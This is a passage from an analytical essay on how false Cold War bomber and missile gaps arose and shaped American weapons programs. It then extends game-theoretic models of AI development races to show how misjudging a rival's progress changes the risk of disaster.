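Service interests cannot account for most of the error. In February 1960 the Army and Navy, which had every reason to estimate low, still expected about 140 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The State Department, which did not buy bombers, leaned towards 200. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard scientist who later became Eisenhower's science adviser, agreed with a forecast of 500 for 1961–62. *Memorandum From Briber to Killian* reports that he even thought the estimators had underrated the reliability and accuracy of Soviet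 missiles. General Maxwell Taylor, a former head of the Army who thought the country relied too much on nuclear weapons, wrote that he had "reluctantly" come to accept the missile gap.

General Nathan Twining, the Air Force officer who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, came closest to confessing when he told the House subcommittee that "we are prone" to stress American deficiencies "because it gets us more money". He was complaining about the habit, and he was referring to how the military described its own weaknesses. His remark is good evidence of the temptation, but it does not show that anyone in Air Force intelligence raised a Soviet figure to get a bigger budget.

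### Symington, Alsop and Kennedy

Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator, got some of his information from Thomas Lanphier of Convair, the company that built the Atlas, the first American ICBM. In August 1958 the two men met Dulles, and Lanphier claimed that the Soviets had tested far more ICBMs than the CIA had counted. Dulles said they had fired six. An inquiry found no evidence for Lanphier's claim. One guess was that his Air Force sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

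In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so Lanphier reasonably saw that six tests did not fit a forecast of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. He concluded that the test count was wrong, not the forecast. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff slowly came to think that the forecast was wrong, but they had little to replace it with.

Symington told Eisenhower on 29 August that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything, but he did not mention the U-2 flights, which were kept secret from Congress. Kaplan writes that Symington and most other Democrats heard only the Air Force's numbers, so official reassurances sounded foolish or dishonest to them.

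The columnist Joseph Alsop had also promoted the missile gap. On 25 September 1961, four days after the agencies cut their estimate, he disclosed the change in the Washington Post. He wrote that the previous maximum for the current Soviet force had been around 200, almost enough for a surprise attack, and that the new maximum was well under 50. His figure of 200 matches the top of the February 1960 range, which the agencies had already lowered in June 1961. His column therefore made the September correction look more sudden than it was.

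John F. Kennedy had less excuse than Symington had in 1958, because the CIA briefed him during his presidential campaign. Day cites a letter from Dulles to Eisenhower showing that Dulles briefed Kennedy for just over two hours on 23 July 1960 and covered Soviet missiles and bombers. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department, so the briefing may have given him only the Soviet half of the comparison.

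In October Kennedy said on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war". Day is right that Kennedy knew something of the intelligence by then, but Dulles's letter, as Day describes it, does not record which numbers he heard. In the national estimate issued nine days after the briefing, Dulles favoured a forecast of 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. If he told Kennedy something similar, the briefing would have supported the claim that the Soviets would have a large force. Even Gates had conceded a moderate Soviet lead in missiles. Kennedy differed from the administration mainly in treating that lead as decisive, and he also preferred the Air Force's figures to those officials had given in open and closed hearings.

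Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association doubts that anyone can reach firm conclusions about the motives of the Air Force or the Democrats, though both gained from the high numbers. None of these accounts documents an officer or politician giving a figure he knew to be false. In a taped conversation after the gap had vanished, Kennedy's Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, blamed the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic" people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy joked that he had helped spread it.

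### What British analysts made of the same evidence

Between 1957 and 1961, British analysts estimated the Soviet ICBM program more accurately than the Americans did, although the two worked from very similar, perhaps largely the same, raw intelligence. Huw Dylan's history of Britain's Joint Intelligence Bureau, which handled economic, scientific and technical intelligence, also concludes that the bureau did better than its American counterparts on the missile gap, according to Reviews in History's *Defence Intelligence and the Cold War*.

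The Americans and the British had nearly the same evidence, so a shortage of evidence cannot by itself explain why the American estimates were so much too high. The difference was probably in what each country assumed about the Soviets. But the British do not seem to have had a generally better method. For most of the period, they did relatively poorly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which threatened Britain. Some of their assumptions may have suited one Soviet program better than the other. Analysts in both countries were also slow to change their minds.

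The comparison does not cleanly separate the effect of assumptions from that of interests. No British service was asking for money to build an ICBM force, so none had the American Air Force's reason to favour a high figure. Few records survive of how the bureau reached its judgments, so it is hard to say how much of its success was due to skill.

### The estimators' defence

Stoertz admitted in his 1968 paper for the CIA that the estimates of 1957 to 1960 "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects. He argued that they contributed to the missile gap crisis but "did not cause it". He blamed public comparisons of Soviet capabilities with American plans, and the impression that Soviet missile tests and space flights made on everyone, including the estimators. The estimators made no such comparisons and did not publish their work. They invited dissent and consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles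 in 1958–59. Stoertz was defending work he knew firsthand, since he had joined the staff of Kent's board in 1956, as he recalls in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (1986).

Stoertz is right that Sputnik would have frightened Americans even without an intelligence estimate. His point about comparisons is weaker. The agencies had calculated how many Soviet missiles it would take to cripple SAC, and he himself writes that they expected mid-1961 to be the Soviet Union's greatest opportunity to gain an advantage. Critics of the administration were warning of much the same thing.

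Defense secretaries drew on the secret estimates in testimony, so secrecy did not keep them out of the debate. Secrecy may also have prolonged the error. Kaplan writes that after 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, whose strategists then relied on Air Force figures. They tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, which they thought were cautiously low numbers, unaware that some agencies expected only 50.

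The agencies had jointly accepted the figure of 500, and McElroy's three-to-one ratio was based on estimates of that kind. The Air Force would no doubt have produced high figures whatever the other agencies concluded, but a senator who quoted those figures would have had a much weaker case if the agencies had agreed on a few dozen.

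## Did the false gaps speed up American weapons programs?

### More B-52s

In 1956 Boeing was building about six B-52s a month and aiming for 17. Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's Defense Secretary, raised the goal to 20 shortly before the Air Force told a Senate subcommittee that Soviet factories were building heavy bombers faster than Boeing was. That summer, Congress voted the Air Force roughly $900 million more than Eisenhower had asked for. In 1957 Wilson said that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production and cut the goal to 15, according to TIME's *Airplane Slowdown*.

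So the scare raised the production goal by three aircraft a month for about a year. Boeing was so far below the old goal that the higher goal may have produced few extra bombers before Wilson withdrew it. He also had other reasons to slow production. An improved B-52 was in testing, and a slower schedule would leave the Air Force with fewer of the old model. At the same time, he cut the goal for the KC-135, a jet tanker, although the Air Force was short of tankers and was receiving only two or three a month. Soviet bomber numbers can hardly explain that cut, and he may have wanted to save money.

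Belfield thinks the bomber gap had a much larger effect. He writes in *Are you really in a race?* that the United States responded to the high estimates of 1954 to 1957 by building up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. But the largest group were B-47s, medium bombers already in production several years before the Bison first flew over Moscow. The Air Force had only 555 B-52s even in mid-1961. The bomber gap probably added some B-52s to a fleet that would have been very large anyway.

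### Missiles ordered before Sputnik

By the end of 1955 the United States was developing two ICBMs, Atlas and Titan, and two intermediate-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, which could reach the Soviet Union only from bases nearer to it. That year, two years before Sputnik, the Defense Secretary gave Jupiter the same top priority that Atlas and the rest of the ICBM program already had. The Navy, which was working with the Army on Jupiter, soon left to develop Polaris, a smaller missile that submarines could carry. The first Atlas test flight failed in June 1957, two months before the Soviets announced a successful ICBM test.

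Eisenhower had also agreed in principle in March 1957 to station Thors in Britain. The agencies did not forecast 500 Soviet missiles until that December, so the forecast could not have caused any of these decisions. But American officials were already worried in 1955 that the Soviets would build a long-range missile first. The Soviets did test one first, though the United States was first to deploy one.

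This leaves a narrower question about how much the later overestimate added to programs that were already under way.

### The Gaither Report

The report most closely associated with the missile gap began as a study of fallout shelters. The National Security Council authorized the study on 4 April 1957, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and heard the results on 7 November, a month after Sputnik. More than ninety people worked on it, at first under H. Rowan Gaither, after whom the report is named.

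The group, officially called the Security Resources Panel, advised Eisenhower in its *Report to the President* (1957) to raise the planned first force of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and the planned force of Thors and Jupiters from 60 to 240. It also wanted Polaris sooner and up to 500 bombers able to take off with their weapons before an attack arrived. Eventually, it wanted a force that could respond within 7 to 22 minutes, depending on the base.

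They estimated that strengthening the nuclear forces would cost $19 billion over five years. Protecting civilians, mainly with fallout shelters and air and missile defenses, would cost another $25 billion. The whole defense budget was then $38 billion a year. They considered the next two years "critical" because by 1959 the Soviets might be able to attack with ICBMs, and the American bombers would be almost completely vulnerable to them.

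The panel took its figures for Soviet strength from the intelligence agencies. It also complained that the United States had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, and urged the government to gather better intelligence even at some risk. A U.S. congressional hearing record shows that the committee that published the declassified text two decades later said the report had "invented the first missile gap", which is unfair to the panel.

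Some of the panel's advice did not depend on Soviet missiles. The panel considered a surprise attack by Soviet bombers a present danger, and the bomber alert was the first measure it proposed against one. Its case for 600 ICBMs depended much more on the forecast, because it wanted them to match an expected early Soviet force. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, asked in a National Security Council discussion whether the panel was right that missiles could cripple the bomber force in 1959–60, according to a record posted online by the advocacy group ICAAD. The panel was wrong, because the Soviets had at most four ICBMs in place during 1960.

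### What Eisenhower refused and what he approved

Eisenhower turned down the national shelter program, the panel's most expensive proposal, and ordered fewer ICBMs than it wanted. He worried that large, lasting increases in military spending would damage the economy, and he thought American bombers already deterred Moscow. He could not fully explain his confidence in public without revealing the U-2 flights. Naftali told the JFK Library audience that Eisenhower's frustration over all this led to his farewell warning about the "military-industrial complex", the alliance of armed services and arms makers.

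But in January 1958 he did ask Congress for about $1.3 billion in extra defense money, mainly for missiles, warning radar and the dispersal of bombers. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programs that the government started or sped up after the Soviet launches of 1957. Polaris was the clearest case of a program speeding up. The Navy had been aiming for about 1963, but after Sputnik it moved the date up to 1960, when the first submarine went on patrol. The United States also placed 60 Thors in Britain and 45 Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. Those 105 missiles were more than the 60 planned before the Gaither Report but less than half of what the panel had asked for.

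The Minuteman ICBM burned solid fuel, so a crew could keep it ready in an underground silo and fire it almost at once. In February 1958, planners expected to have 400 Minutemen, 90 Atlases and 110 Titans by 1964, according to *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958). That total of 600 ICBMs matched what the Gaither panel had proposed three months earlier. But the planners scheduled only 80 for 1961, the year many people expected to be the most dangerous.

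The table below compares that plan with the one McNamara proposed in September 1961 and with the Soviet force. The Soviet numbers through 1963 are from Parkinson and Potter, and the 1964 number is McNamara's forecast.

| Middle of year | US ICBMs, February 1958 plan | US ICBMs, September 1961 plan | Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 80 | 42 (in place) | 4 |
| 1962 | 140 | 126 | 38 |
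| 1963 | 300 | 363 | 91 |
| 1964 | 600 | 849 | 200–400 (forecast) |

In mid-1961 the United States had only about half the ICBMs it had planned for that date. Atlas and Titan had fallen behind schedule despite the money and urgency behind them. But the number of missiles planned for 1964 grew by 249, including 200 Minutemen, between February 1958 and September 1961, while intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force by far more than half.

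### Kennedy speeds up Polaris

Ten days after taking office, on 30 January 1961, Kennedy ordered faster production of Polaris. On 28 March he announced a second increase, to 29 submarines with 464 missiles. In *Promise and Power*, a biography of McNamara, Shapley (2013) explains that more Polaris missiles were the fastest way to close the supposed missile gap and deter a Soviet first strike.

Between these two announcements, McNamara casually told reporters that he did not think the United States was in any danger from a missile gap. TIME's *Action in the E Ring* dates the remark to early February and calls it his only public stumble, because Kennedy had campaigned on the gap. Kaplan says people in power understood fairly well by about March that there was no gap, or that any gap favored the United States.

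Early in 1961, Kennedy's defense secretary doubted the missile gap, but an intelligence estimate supported it, so it is too simple to say that Kennedy knowingly sped up Polaris to answer an imaginary threat. In June the agencies still jointly estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. Kennedy said of the conflicting numbers, "I want us to err on the side of security."

Polaris was also a sensible purchase for a country that might have overestimated its rival. Because an enemy could not easily find the submarines, they didn't have to fire quickly to survive, and they would still be useful if the Soviets built a large force later. Naftali and Kaplan discuss the harder question of why the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

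### A thousand Minutemen

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 900 Minuteman missiles in silos and 100 on mobile launchers by mid-1967. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 mobile. McNamara made his recommendation in the same month that the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. He thought the Soviets had 25 to 50 operational launchers, but he agreed that they were building at a deliberate pace. He later dropped the mobile version, and the total stayed at 1,000.

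McNamara based his argument mainly on missiles the Soviets had not yet built. He expected them to have 200 to 400 ICBMs in mid-1964, but he assured Kennedy that the United States would have about 850 by then. That matched the worst-case forecast of the Air Force, the service with the worst record on Soviet missiles. He also proposed enough factory capacity to build more than 60 Minutemen a month, in case the Soviets exceeded even that forecast.

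The rest of the case came from doctrine, the official view of how to fight a nuclear war. McNamara wanted to be able to hit Soviet bases and missile sites after a Soviet first strike while keeping other weapons in reserve to threaten Soviet cities. He rejected a force that could only destroy cities in reply to an attack. He also rejected one big enough to disarm the Soviets in a first strike, because it would almost certainly fail and might provoke an arms race.

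This doctrine made the size of the American force depend on forecasts of the Soviet one, since each new Soviet missile site was another target. McNamara listed 1,350 to 2,200 targets for 1967. At the top of the range, half were hardened Soviet missile sites, although he wrote that there was "no evidence now" that the Soviets were hardening their missiles. He thought they were likely to do so because it would be logical. The estimators of 1960 had reasoned similarly when they worked out how many missiles the Soviets would need.

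McNamara showed that the services' larger force would be poor value. By his figures, it would cost about $10 billion more over five years than the smaller force. In the middle case for 1965, either force could still destroy 80% of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities after a Soviet surprise attack, though the larger force did much better against some military targets, such as unprotected missile sites. But McNamara compared only these two forces, so Kennedy could not tell from the figures what he would lose by buying 600 Minutemen instead of 1,000.

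Kaplan says the White House wanted 600 missiles. The Joint Chiefs were pressing for 2,000, and SAC, the bomber command, for 10,000. When Kennedy asked McNamara why he had chosen 1,000, he said, "That's all I can get the Chiefs down to." McNamara was also canceling more than a dozen weapons the services wanted and forcing generals to justify their requests with calculations. Kaplan believes McNamara thought 1,000 was as low as he could go without a revolt.

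A document held by the National Security Archive gives a small example of that pressure. On 11 September 1961 the Joint Chiefs told McNamara they worried that nuclear strength would fall as the B-47s retired, and he added to his program in response.

Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), a history of Kennedy's missile program, also puts politics ahead of strategy. Ball argues that the administration settled on its missile numbers largely through bargaining with the services and Congress, after a campaign in which Kennedy had promised to do more than Eisenhower. Naftali stresses a different political risk, that the United States could be behind four years later if it held back and the Soviets then started a big program. He told the JFK Library audience that Kennedy asked McNamara about buying fewer missiles because the Soviets had fewer than expected.

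The political explanation probably explains why the number was 1,000 rather than 600, but it doesn't explain as well why nobody with power wanted 200. Even the White House's preferred force was more than six times what the Soviets had in mid-1963. McNamara's worry about a later Soviet build-up also turned out to be reasonable. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, the Soviets began a massive expansion in about 1965. Kaplan notes that the American program may have provoked it, though others think the Soviets would have expanded anyway.

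### Did the correction slow anything?

Prados told the same audience that the discovery led the United States to "cut back the Minuteman", but the cut was only relative to what the generals had asked for. The new estimate helped McNamara resist a force of 2,600, but the 600 Minutemen he planned for mid-1964 were still 50 percent more than planners had wanted in early 1958.

The correction seems to have had more effect on other spending. Bird and Bird write that the September estimate gave the government its first sound basis in more than seven years for reorganizing its weapons purchases, which it did in 1962 and 1963. According to Naftali, officials also began to worry less about a Soviet surprise attack and more about communist subversion in poorer countries, and put more effort into counterinsurgency and conventional forces.

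In February 1963 Kennedy asked for a history of the missile gap, and he asked again when it was slow to arrive. Naftali guesses that he wanted it to help him argue for buying fewer Minutemen in the next budget. If so, he did not succeed, since a later Pentagon budget paper, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, kept the force at the approved 1,000. The American build-up levelled off in 1965, which *American Foreign Relations* attributes to the country's existing superiority and the cost of the Vietnam War.

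The limit on missiles didn't hold down the number of warheads for long either. The Air Force later replaced 550 Minutemen with a model that carried three warheads each. Kaplan calculates that this gave the Air Force a little over 2,000 warheads, about the number of missiles the Chiefs had first wanted.

The bomber scare was easier to reverse than the missile scare. Wilson raised Boeing's production goal, then lowered it within about a year, before Boeing had reached it. The missile estimate was nearly four years old by the time the agencies corrected it, and factories, doctrine and a president's campaign promises had come to depend on it.

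### Gilpatric's speech

On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear strength. Alsop had already disclosed the lower estimate in the Washington Post, but Gilpatric was speaking for the government. Nobody in the administration seems to have proposed telling Khrushchev privately, although the Kennedy brothers had a secret channel to him. Naftali finds this odd but does not think the speech was reckless.

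Belfield points out that the speech came at a bad time. Khrushchev was in the middle of a Communist Party congress, and four days earlier he had dropped his demand for a German peace treaty by the end of the year. The speech could look like Kennedy's reply, and a deliberate humiliation. Belfield also describes the huge Soviet nuclear test of 30 October as part of the immediate response to the speech. That is unlikely, because Khrushchev had already told the congress on 17 October that his scientists would soon explode a 50-megaton bomb.

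Naftali has better evidence for a slower effect. Soviet records released in about 2003 show Khrushchev telling his senior colleagues that the Americans now meant to use their strength as he had used his bluff. According to Naftali, Khrushchev responded by putting pressure on the Americans around the world in 1962, which led to the Cuban missile crisis. Naftali says Khrushchev had many reasons for doing this, but his new insecurity was the most powerful. Naftali admits that nobody can know whether a private message would have worked better.

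If Naftali is right, the way the government corrected the error was itself a serious danger. But Naftali also thinks the correction helped Kennedy, because the lower estimates of mid-1961 came in time for him to stand firm over Berlin that summer with more confidence.

### Five years early?

Belfield calls it "plausible" that the missile gap brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by around five years. This is conjecture, because he gets the figure from the date when the Soviets began to build up their own forces, and so assumes that the Americans would otherwise have waited for them.

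The false gaps are very unlikely to have brought the first American ICBMs forward by five years. Atlas entered service in September 1959, according to the Arms Control Association. A five-year delay would have moved that to 1964, even though Atlas had top priority from 1955 and a plan for 80 ICBMs existed before the Gaither panel reported. A correct forecast in 1957 would still have shown the first Soviet missile arriving in about 1960. Even the acceleration of Polaris by about three years was partly due to Sputnik itself, not just the missile gap.

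Belfield's claim is more believable for the large force of the mid-1960s. Without the scare, the planners of 1958 might well have asked for fewer than 600 missiles, and Kennedy could not have campaigned on a missile gap. Congress and the services would still have wanted Minuteman, which was cheaper to run and much harder to destroy than Atlas. It seems as plausible that the United States would have reached several hundred missiles a year or two later as five years later, and no document shows which is right. The scare probably had more effect on how many missiles the United States bought than on when it got its first ones.

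### Less time to decide

Belfield's main charge in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is that the mistaken sprint hastened the day when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The short time matters because missiles, unlike bombers, can't be recalled. But the danger comes from both sides having ICBMs, and the Soviets were developing theirs anyway. At most, the overestimate brought the large forces and short decision times forward by however much it sped up the build-up.

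McNamara's table shows the number of nuclear weapons on alert rising from 1,390 in mid-1961 to a planned 2,350 a year later and 4,180 by 1967. Part of the first increase probably came from bombers. A biography of McNamara reposted on PaperBackSwap reports that he raised the share of SAC's bombers on 15-minute ground alert from 25% to 50%. Keeping more armed aircraft ready to leave at short notice created more chances for a mistake, but it also had a safety purpose, because a president whose bombers could survive an attack had less reason to strike first.

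It is harder to show that the scare put untested weapons into service. According to Belfield's timeline, the first successful American ICBM test was on 28 November 1958, and the Air Force declared Atlas operational less than ten months later. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol about four months after a submerged submarine first fired the missile. Both schedules left little time to find and fix faults. But the Air Force had decided in the mid-1950s, before anyone forecast 500 Soviet missiles, to build factories and bases for its ICBMs while it was still testing them. Rushed weapons programs have had serious accidents, but blaming one on the missile gap would require evidence that someone skipped a test or safeguard because of the estimates of Soviet missiles.

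## Does believing a rival is close lead to more risk?

Historical records rarely show what a government would have done if it had estimated its rival's progress correctly. A mathematical model can help, because one can change a single belief, hold everything else fixed and calculate the difference. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of an AI race that several later models build on.

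### How a small lead leads to less safety

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

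A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival wins safely instead. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It is indifferent between the two when

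s − D = s(1 − e), which gives s = D/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of D/e, where D is its lead, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e. If it took more care, the second team would undercut it and win, while taking less would add risk without improving its chance of winning. The leader always wins, but a close rival still makes the race dangerous because the leader gives up safety to stay ahead.

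### What happens when the leader is wrong

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider teams that misjudge each other, so the following example extends their model. In it, the leader acts on a mistaken estimate of its lead, while the rival knows both teams' capabilities and can predict what the leader will do.

Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the leader's true lead is 0.6. A leader with a correct estimate chooses a safety of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. If the leader thinks its lead is only 0.2, it chooses 0.25, and the risk rises to 75%. The leader gains nothing from the extra risk, since it would have won anyway. It could have chosen a safety of almost 0.6 and still beaten a rival that took no precautions.

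Now suppose the leader thinks it is 0.8 ahead, so it chooses complete safety. The rival can then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. It prefers to do this because winning is worth almost 0.4 to it, compared with only 0.2 for losing. The risk of disaster is then about 60%.

| Lead the leader thinks it has | Leader's safety | Who wins | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
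| 0.4 | 0.50 | Leader | 50% |
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.75 | Leader | 25% |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | Rival | About 79% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | Rival | About 60% |

When the leader overestimates its rival, the risk rises gradually with the size of the error. When it underestimates its rival even slightly, the risk jumps, because it loses the race to a team that has to take fewer precautions to win. A large underestimate is less dangerous than a slight one, because the rival doesn't have to cut as much safety to win.

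People may also disagree about which error is worse. The leader has more reason to fear complacency, because its expected payoff is only about 0.08 if it thinks its lead is 0.8, compared with 0.25 if it thinks its lead is 0.2. A bystander who only wants to avoid a disaster would prefer the complacent leader, because the chance of disaster is then 60% rather than 75%.

A leader may also wrongly believe that it is behind, as the United States did during the missile gap. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive that the weaker team in the same kind of race chooses a safety level 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.75 and the weaker team's is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. A team that led by 0.6 but thought it was 0.6 behind would therefore choose the lower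 level. It would still win, and the risk would be 85%.

Under the same formula, a rival that doesn't know the leader is complacent expects the leader to choose a safety level of 0.75, so it keeps its own at 0.15. If the leader actually chooses complete safety, the rival wins by accident, and the risk is again 85%.

### When there is a closer rival

With more than two teams, the leader's level of safety in the original model depends only on the second-ranked team. So a leader can badly misjudge a distant competitor and still act the same way, as long as it knows another team is closer.

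But Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity towards every other, which is hard to believe of AI companies in rival countries. If enmities differ, each rival sets its own ceiling of D/e on the leader's safety, and the lowest ceiling applies. For example, an American laboratory might lead another American one by 0.1, with an enmity of 0.2 between them, and a Chinese one by 0.6, with an enmity of 0.8. The American rival's ceiling is 0.5 and the Chinese rival's is 0.75, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5.

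If the leader thinks the Chinese laboratory is only 0.3 behind, the Chinese ceiling falls to 0.375 and the risk rises from 50% to 62.5%. A smaller mistake, putting the Chinese laboratory 0.4 behind, would leave the risk at 50%. Without the American competitor, the larger mistake would have raised the risk from 25% to 62.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why overestimating China could have less effect on a laboratory that already has a close competitor at home.

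### Is it safer not to know?

The paper by Armstrong and colleagues drew attention mainly for another result, that teams may be safer knowing less. They compare three situations, in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or not even their own. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were close to the third, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

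Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. In the last case, the danger comes from the teams learning that the race is close. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams are the ones that cut corners, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too.

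The paper's abstract says without qualification that more information means more danger, but in the paper's model, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and precautions slow development a lot compared with the differences in capability. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the formulas give a risk of about 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private, though ignorance is safer than either, at 50%.

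Emery-Xu and colleagues question a different assumption, that the team with the higher score is certain to win. Research depends partly on luck, so they give the weaker team some chance of winning. They use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly a small lead in score raises the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 0, each team is equally likely to win. At 1, a team whose score is 0.25 higher wins about 56% of the time, and at 6 it wins about 82% of the time. When decisiveness is infinite, their model is the same as the original.

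When the model includes luck, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In the main simulation, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness passes 6. Under public knowledge, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are level cut corners. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners doesn't improve a team's chances by much, so even level teams take more care. Teams that know only their own capability become careful more slowly as luck matters more, because much of the risk comes from weak teams trying to catch up.

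The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. For the same range of capabilities and the same enmity, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49.5% whether knowledge is public or private. In both papers, teams are also at least as safe when they know nobody's capability as when they know only their own.

More importantly for overestimates, a team that lacks information in these models has no false beliefs. It knows the range of capabilities its rival might have and how likely each one is. A government that is sure its enemy has hundreds of missiles when the enemy has four is mistaken, so the result that ignorance can be safer doesn't justify leaving its estimate uncorrected. But a correction may not always help, since it might reveal that the race is closer than anyone thought.

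In an online summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write that public knowledge stops actors from wrongly believing they are behind and then starting a dangerous race. They also warn readers not to change their minds too much because of any single model, including their own.

People can also misjudge how decisive a lead would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that hype about rapid and certain progress in a new technology could lead competitors to cut corners needlessly, because they would overestimate how much speed they gain from it. A laboratory could therefore know exactly how close its rival is and still hurry too much, because it wrongly thinks a lead of a few months will be decisive.

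They also consider races in which the losing team can cause a disaster, for example by running dangerous tests before the winner finishes. Each team then has less reason to be careful, because it bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If the teams know nobody's capability, have an enmity of 0.9 and matter equally to overall safety, they choose a safety level 45% lower than if only the winner mattered, unless they already had more than enough reason to choose complete safety. In such a race, a correct estimate of the rival would leave more danger than the simple example suggests.

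### A claim about overestimates and its source

Emery-Xu and colleagues also write that overestimating a rival's technology "may lead an actor to overinvest in capability, increasing risk" compared with a race in which everyone is fully informed. This is almost exactly the claim at issue, but they cite a 2021 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe for it rather than deriving it from their own model. A few pages later, they say the working paper's model assumes everyone knows everyone's capability.

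A later draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), makes the same assumption. In its model, each of two states sees its own level of knowledge and its rival's at the start of every period. Neither state can overestimate the other, so the model cannot show what an overestimate does. The claim that overestimating a rival leads to more risk is plausible and consistent with the worked example above, but it is still a conjecture.

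The draft does show that a close race is not always the most dangerous. In its model, states learn about a technology over time, partly by chance, and their knowledge has three levels. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also to cause a shared disaster. A state at the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

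A state that is behind will risk deploying crude technology if it strongly wants to avoid losing and the technology has a fair chance of working. If it catches up, it becomes more careful because it can get the same performance more safely, so the overall risk falls as the gap closes. But if the state minds losing less, or its crude technology rarely works, it waits while it is behind and deploys only if it catches up, so the risk rises as the gap closes.

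This suggests that overestimating a rival could lead a leader to take either more or less risk, although Stafford and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. Where enmity is high and crude technology works well, a leader takes at least as much risk against a trailing rival as against an equal, partly because it wants to finish before the rival causes a disaster. If it wrongly thought the rival had caught up, it might become more careful. Where the rival would otherwise wait, the leader takes no more risk when ahead than when tied, and sometimes less, so the same mistake could make it more reckless.

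The draft also suggests that more time for safety work can increase danger. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the states can avoid the most powerful versions altogether when each use carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, but they always use them when the chance is below about 17%. Safety research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would stop holding back. Further cuts would reduce the overall risk. So if a correct estimate of a rival frees time for safety work, the benefit may depend on how much that work lowers the chance of disaster.

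### When a competitor gives up

An overestimate can also discourage a competitor from racing. In the simple model with an enmity of 0.8, a team that is 0.8 or more behind has no reason to cut corners. Even if the leader takes every precaution, the team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2 to win, and it would get a payoff of 0.2 by letting the leader win.

A rival's discouragement makes the race safer only if the leader knows about it. Suppose the team is 0.2 behind but thinks it is 0.8 behind, and so stops cutting corners. If the leader knows this, it can choose complete safety and still win. If the leader doesn't know, it still chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the risk remains 75%.

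Whether a team that thinks it is far behind gives up depends on more than the size of the gap. It is more likely to give up if it could accept the other side winning, or if its present technology has little chance of success. Stafford and colleagues compare the contest to a footrace in which runners far behind accept defeat, while those a little closer know they can win only by cheating. They suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might.

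Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of countries giving up on a race. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build a bomb but were unwilling to take the risks of a race they would clearly lose. North Korea went ahead because its enmity was high enough. Countries also stayed out for other reasons, including fear of international retaliation, so the treaty illustrates the model only loosely.

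They also think Khrushchev hoped his missile boasts would discourage the Americans in this way. But the United States was hard to discourage, because it regarded a Soviet victory as intolerable and had the money and industry to catch up.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

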